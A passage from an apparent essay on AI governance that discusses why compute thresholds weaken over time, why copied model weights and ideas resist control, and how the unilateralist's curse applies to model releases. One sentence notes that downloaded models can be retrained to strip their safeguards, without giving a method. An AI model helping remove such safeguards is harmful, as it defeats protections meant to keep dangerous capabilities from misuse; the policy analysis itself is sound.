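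A fixed threshold also covers less each year. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today will take a tenth of that in about two years. If it falls sixfold a year, the same drop takes about 15 months. Governments could keep lowering the limit, but they would then have to watch many more developers, including universities and ordinary start-ups. Small groups of chips would also be hard to find. Controls on compute can therefore delay a small team, but the length of the delay depends on how fast methods improve.

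### Ideas and downloaded models

Physical materials such as uranium are easier to control than digital files, partly because a theft leaves the owner with less material. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so its owner may never learn about the copy. The AI model Qwen3-235B fits on an inexpensive portable drive. To recall a model like that, a government would have to search every computer and drive that might hold a copy.

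Ideas take up even less room, and people can discover them independently. Banning an idea may also draw attention to it. Szilard's colleagues would have wondered what he was hiding, just as the silence on fission made Flerov suspicious. Bostrom considers censorship a stopgap at best. A few years' delay can still be valuable if people use the time to develop a defence, but that requires telling some of them what the threat is.

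AI models are easiest to control before release. A company that keeps a model on its own computers can refuse requests, close accounts and withdraw the model altogether. Once anyone can download it, users can retrain it to remove its safeguards. The unilateralist's curse also applies here. If ten developers have equally capable models and each has a 10 per cent chance of releasing its own, the chance that at least one does so is 65 per cent, and the others can't undo the release.

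After a model is released, an attacker's options depend on what the attack requires besides the model. A model with extensive knowledge of biology can't supply uncommon materials or do laboratory work, so screening DNA orders may be more useful after such a release than before it. A model that could do catastrophic harm purely through software would need only a computer and an internet connection. Tighter computer security would still help, but no supplier could block the attack by refusing an order.
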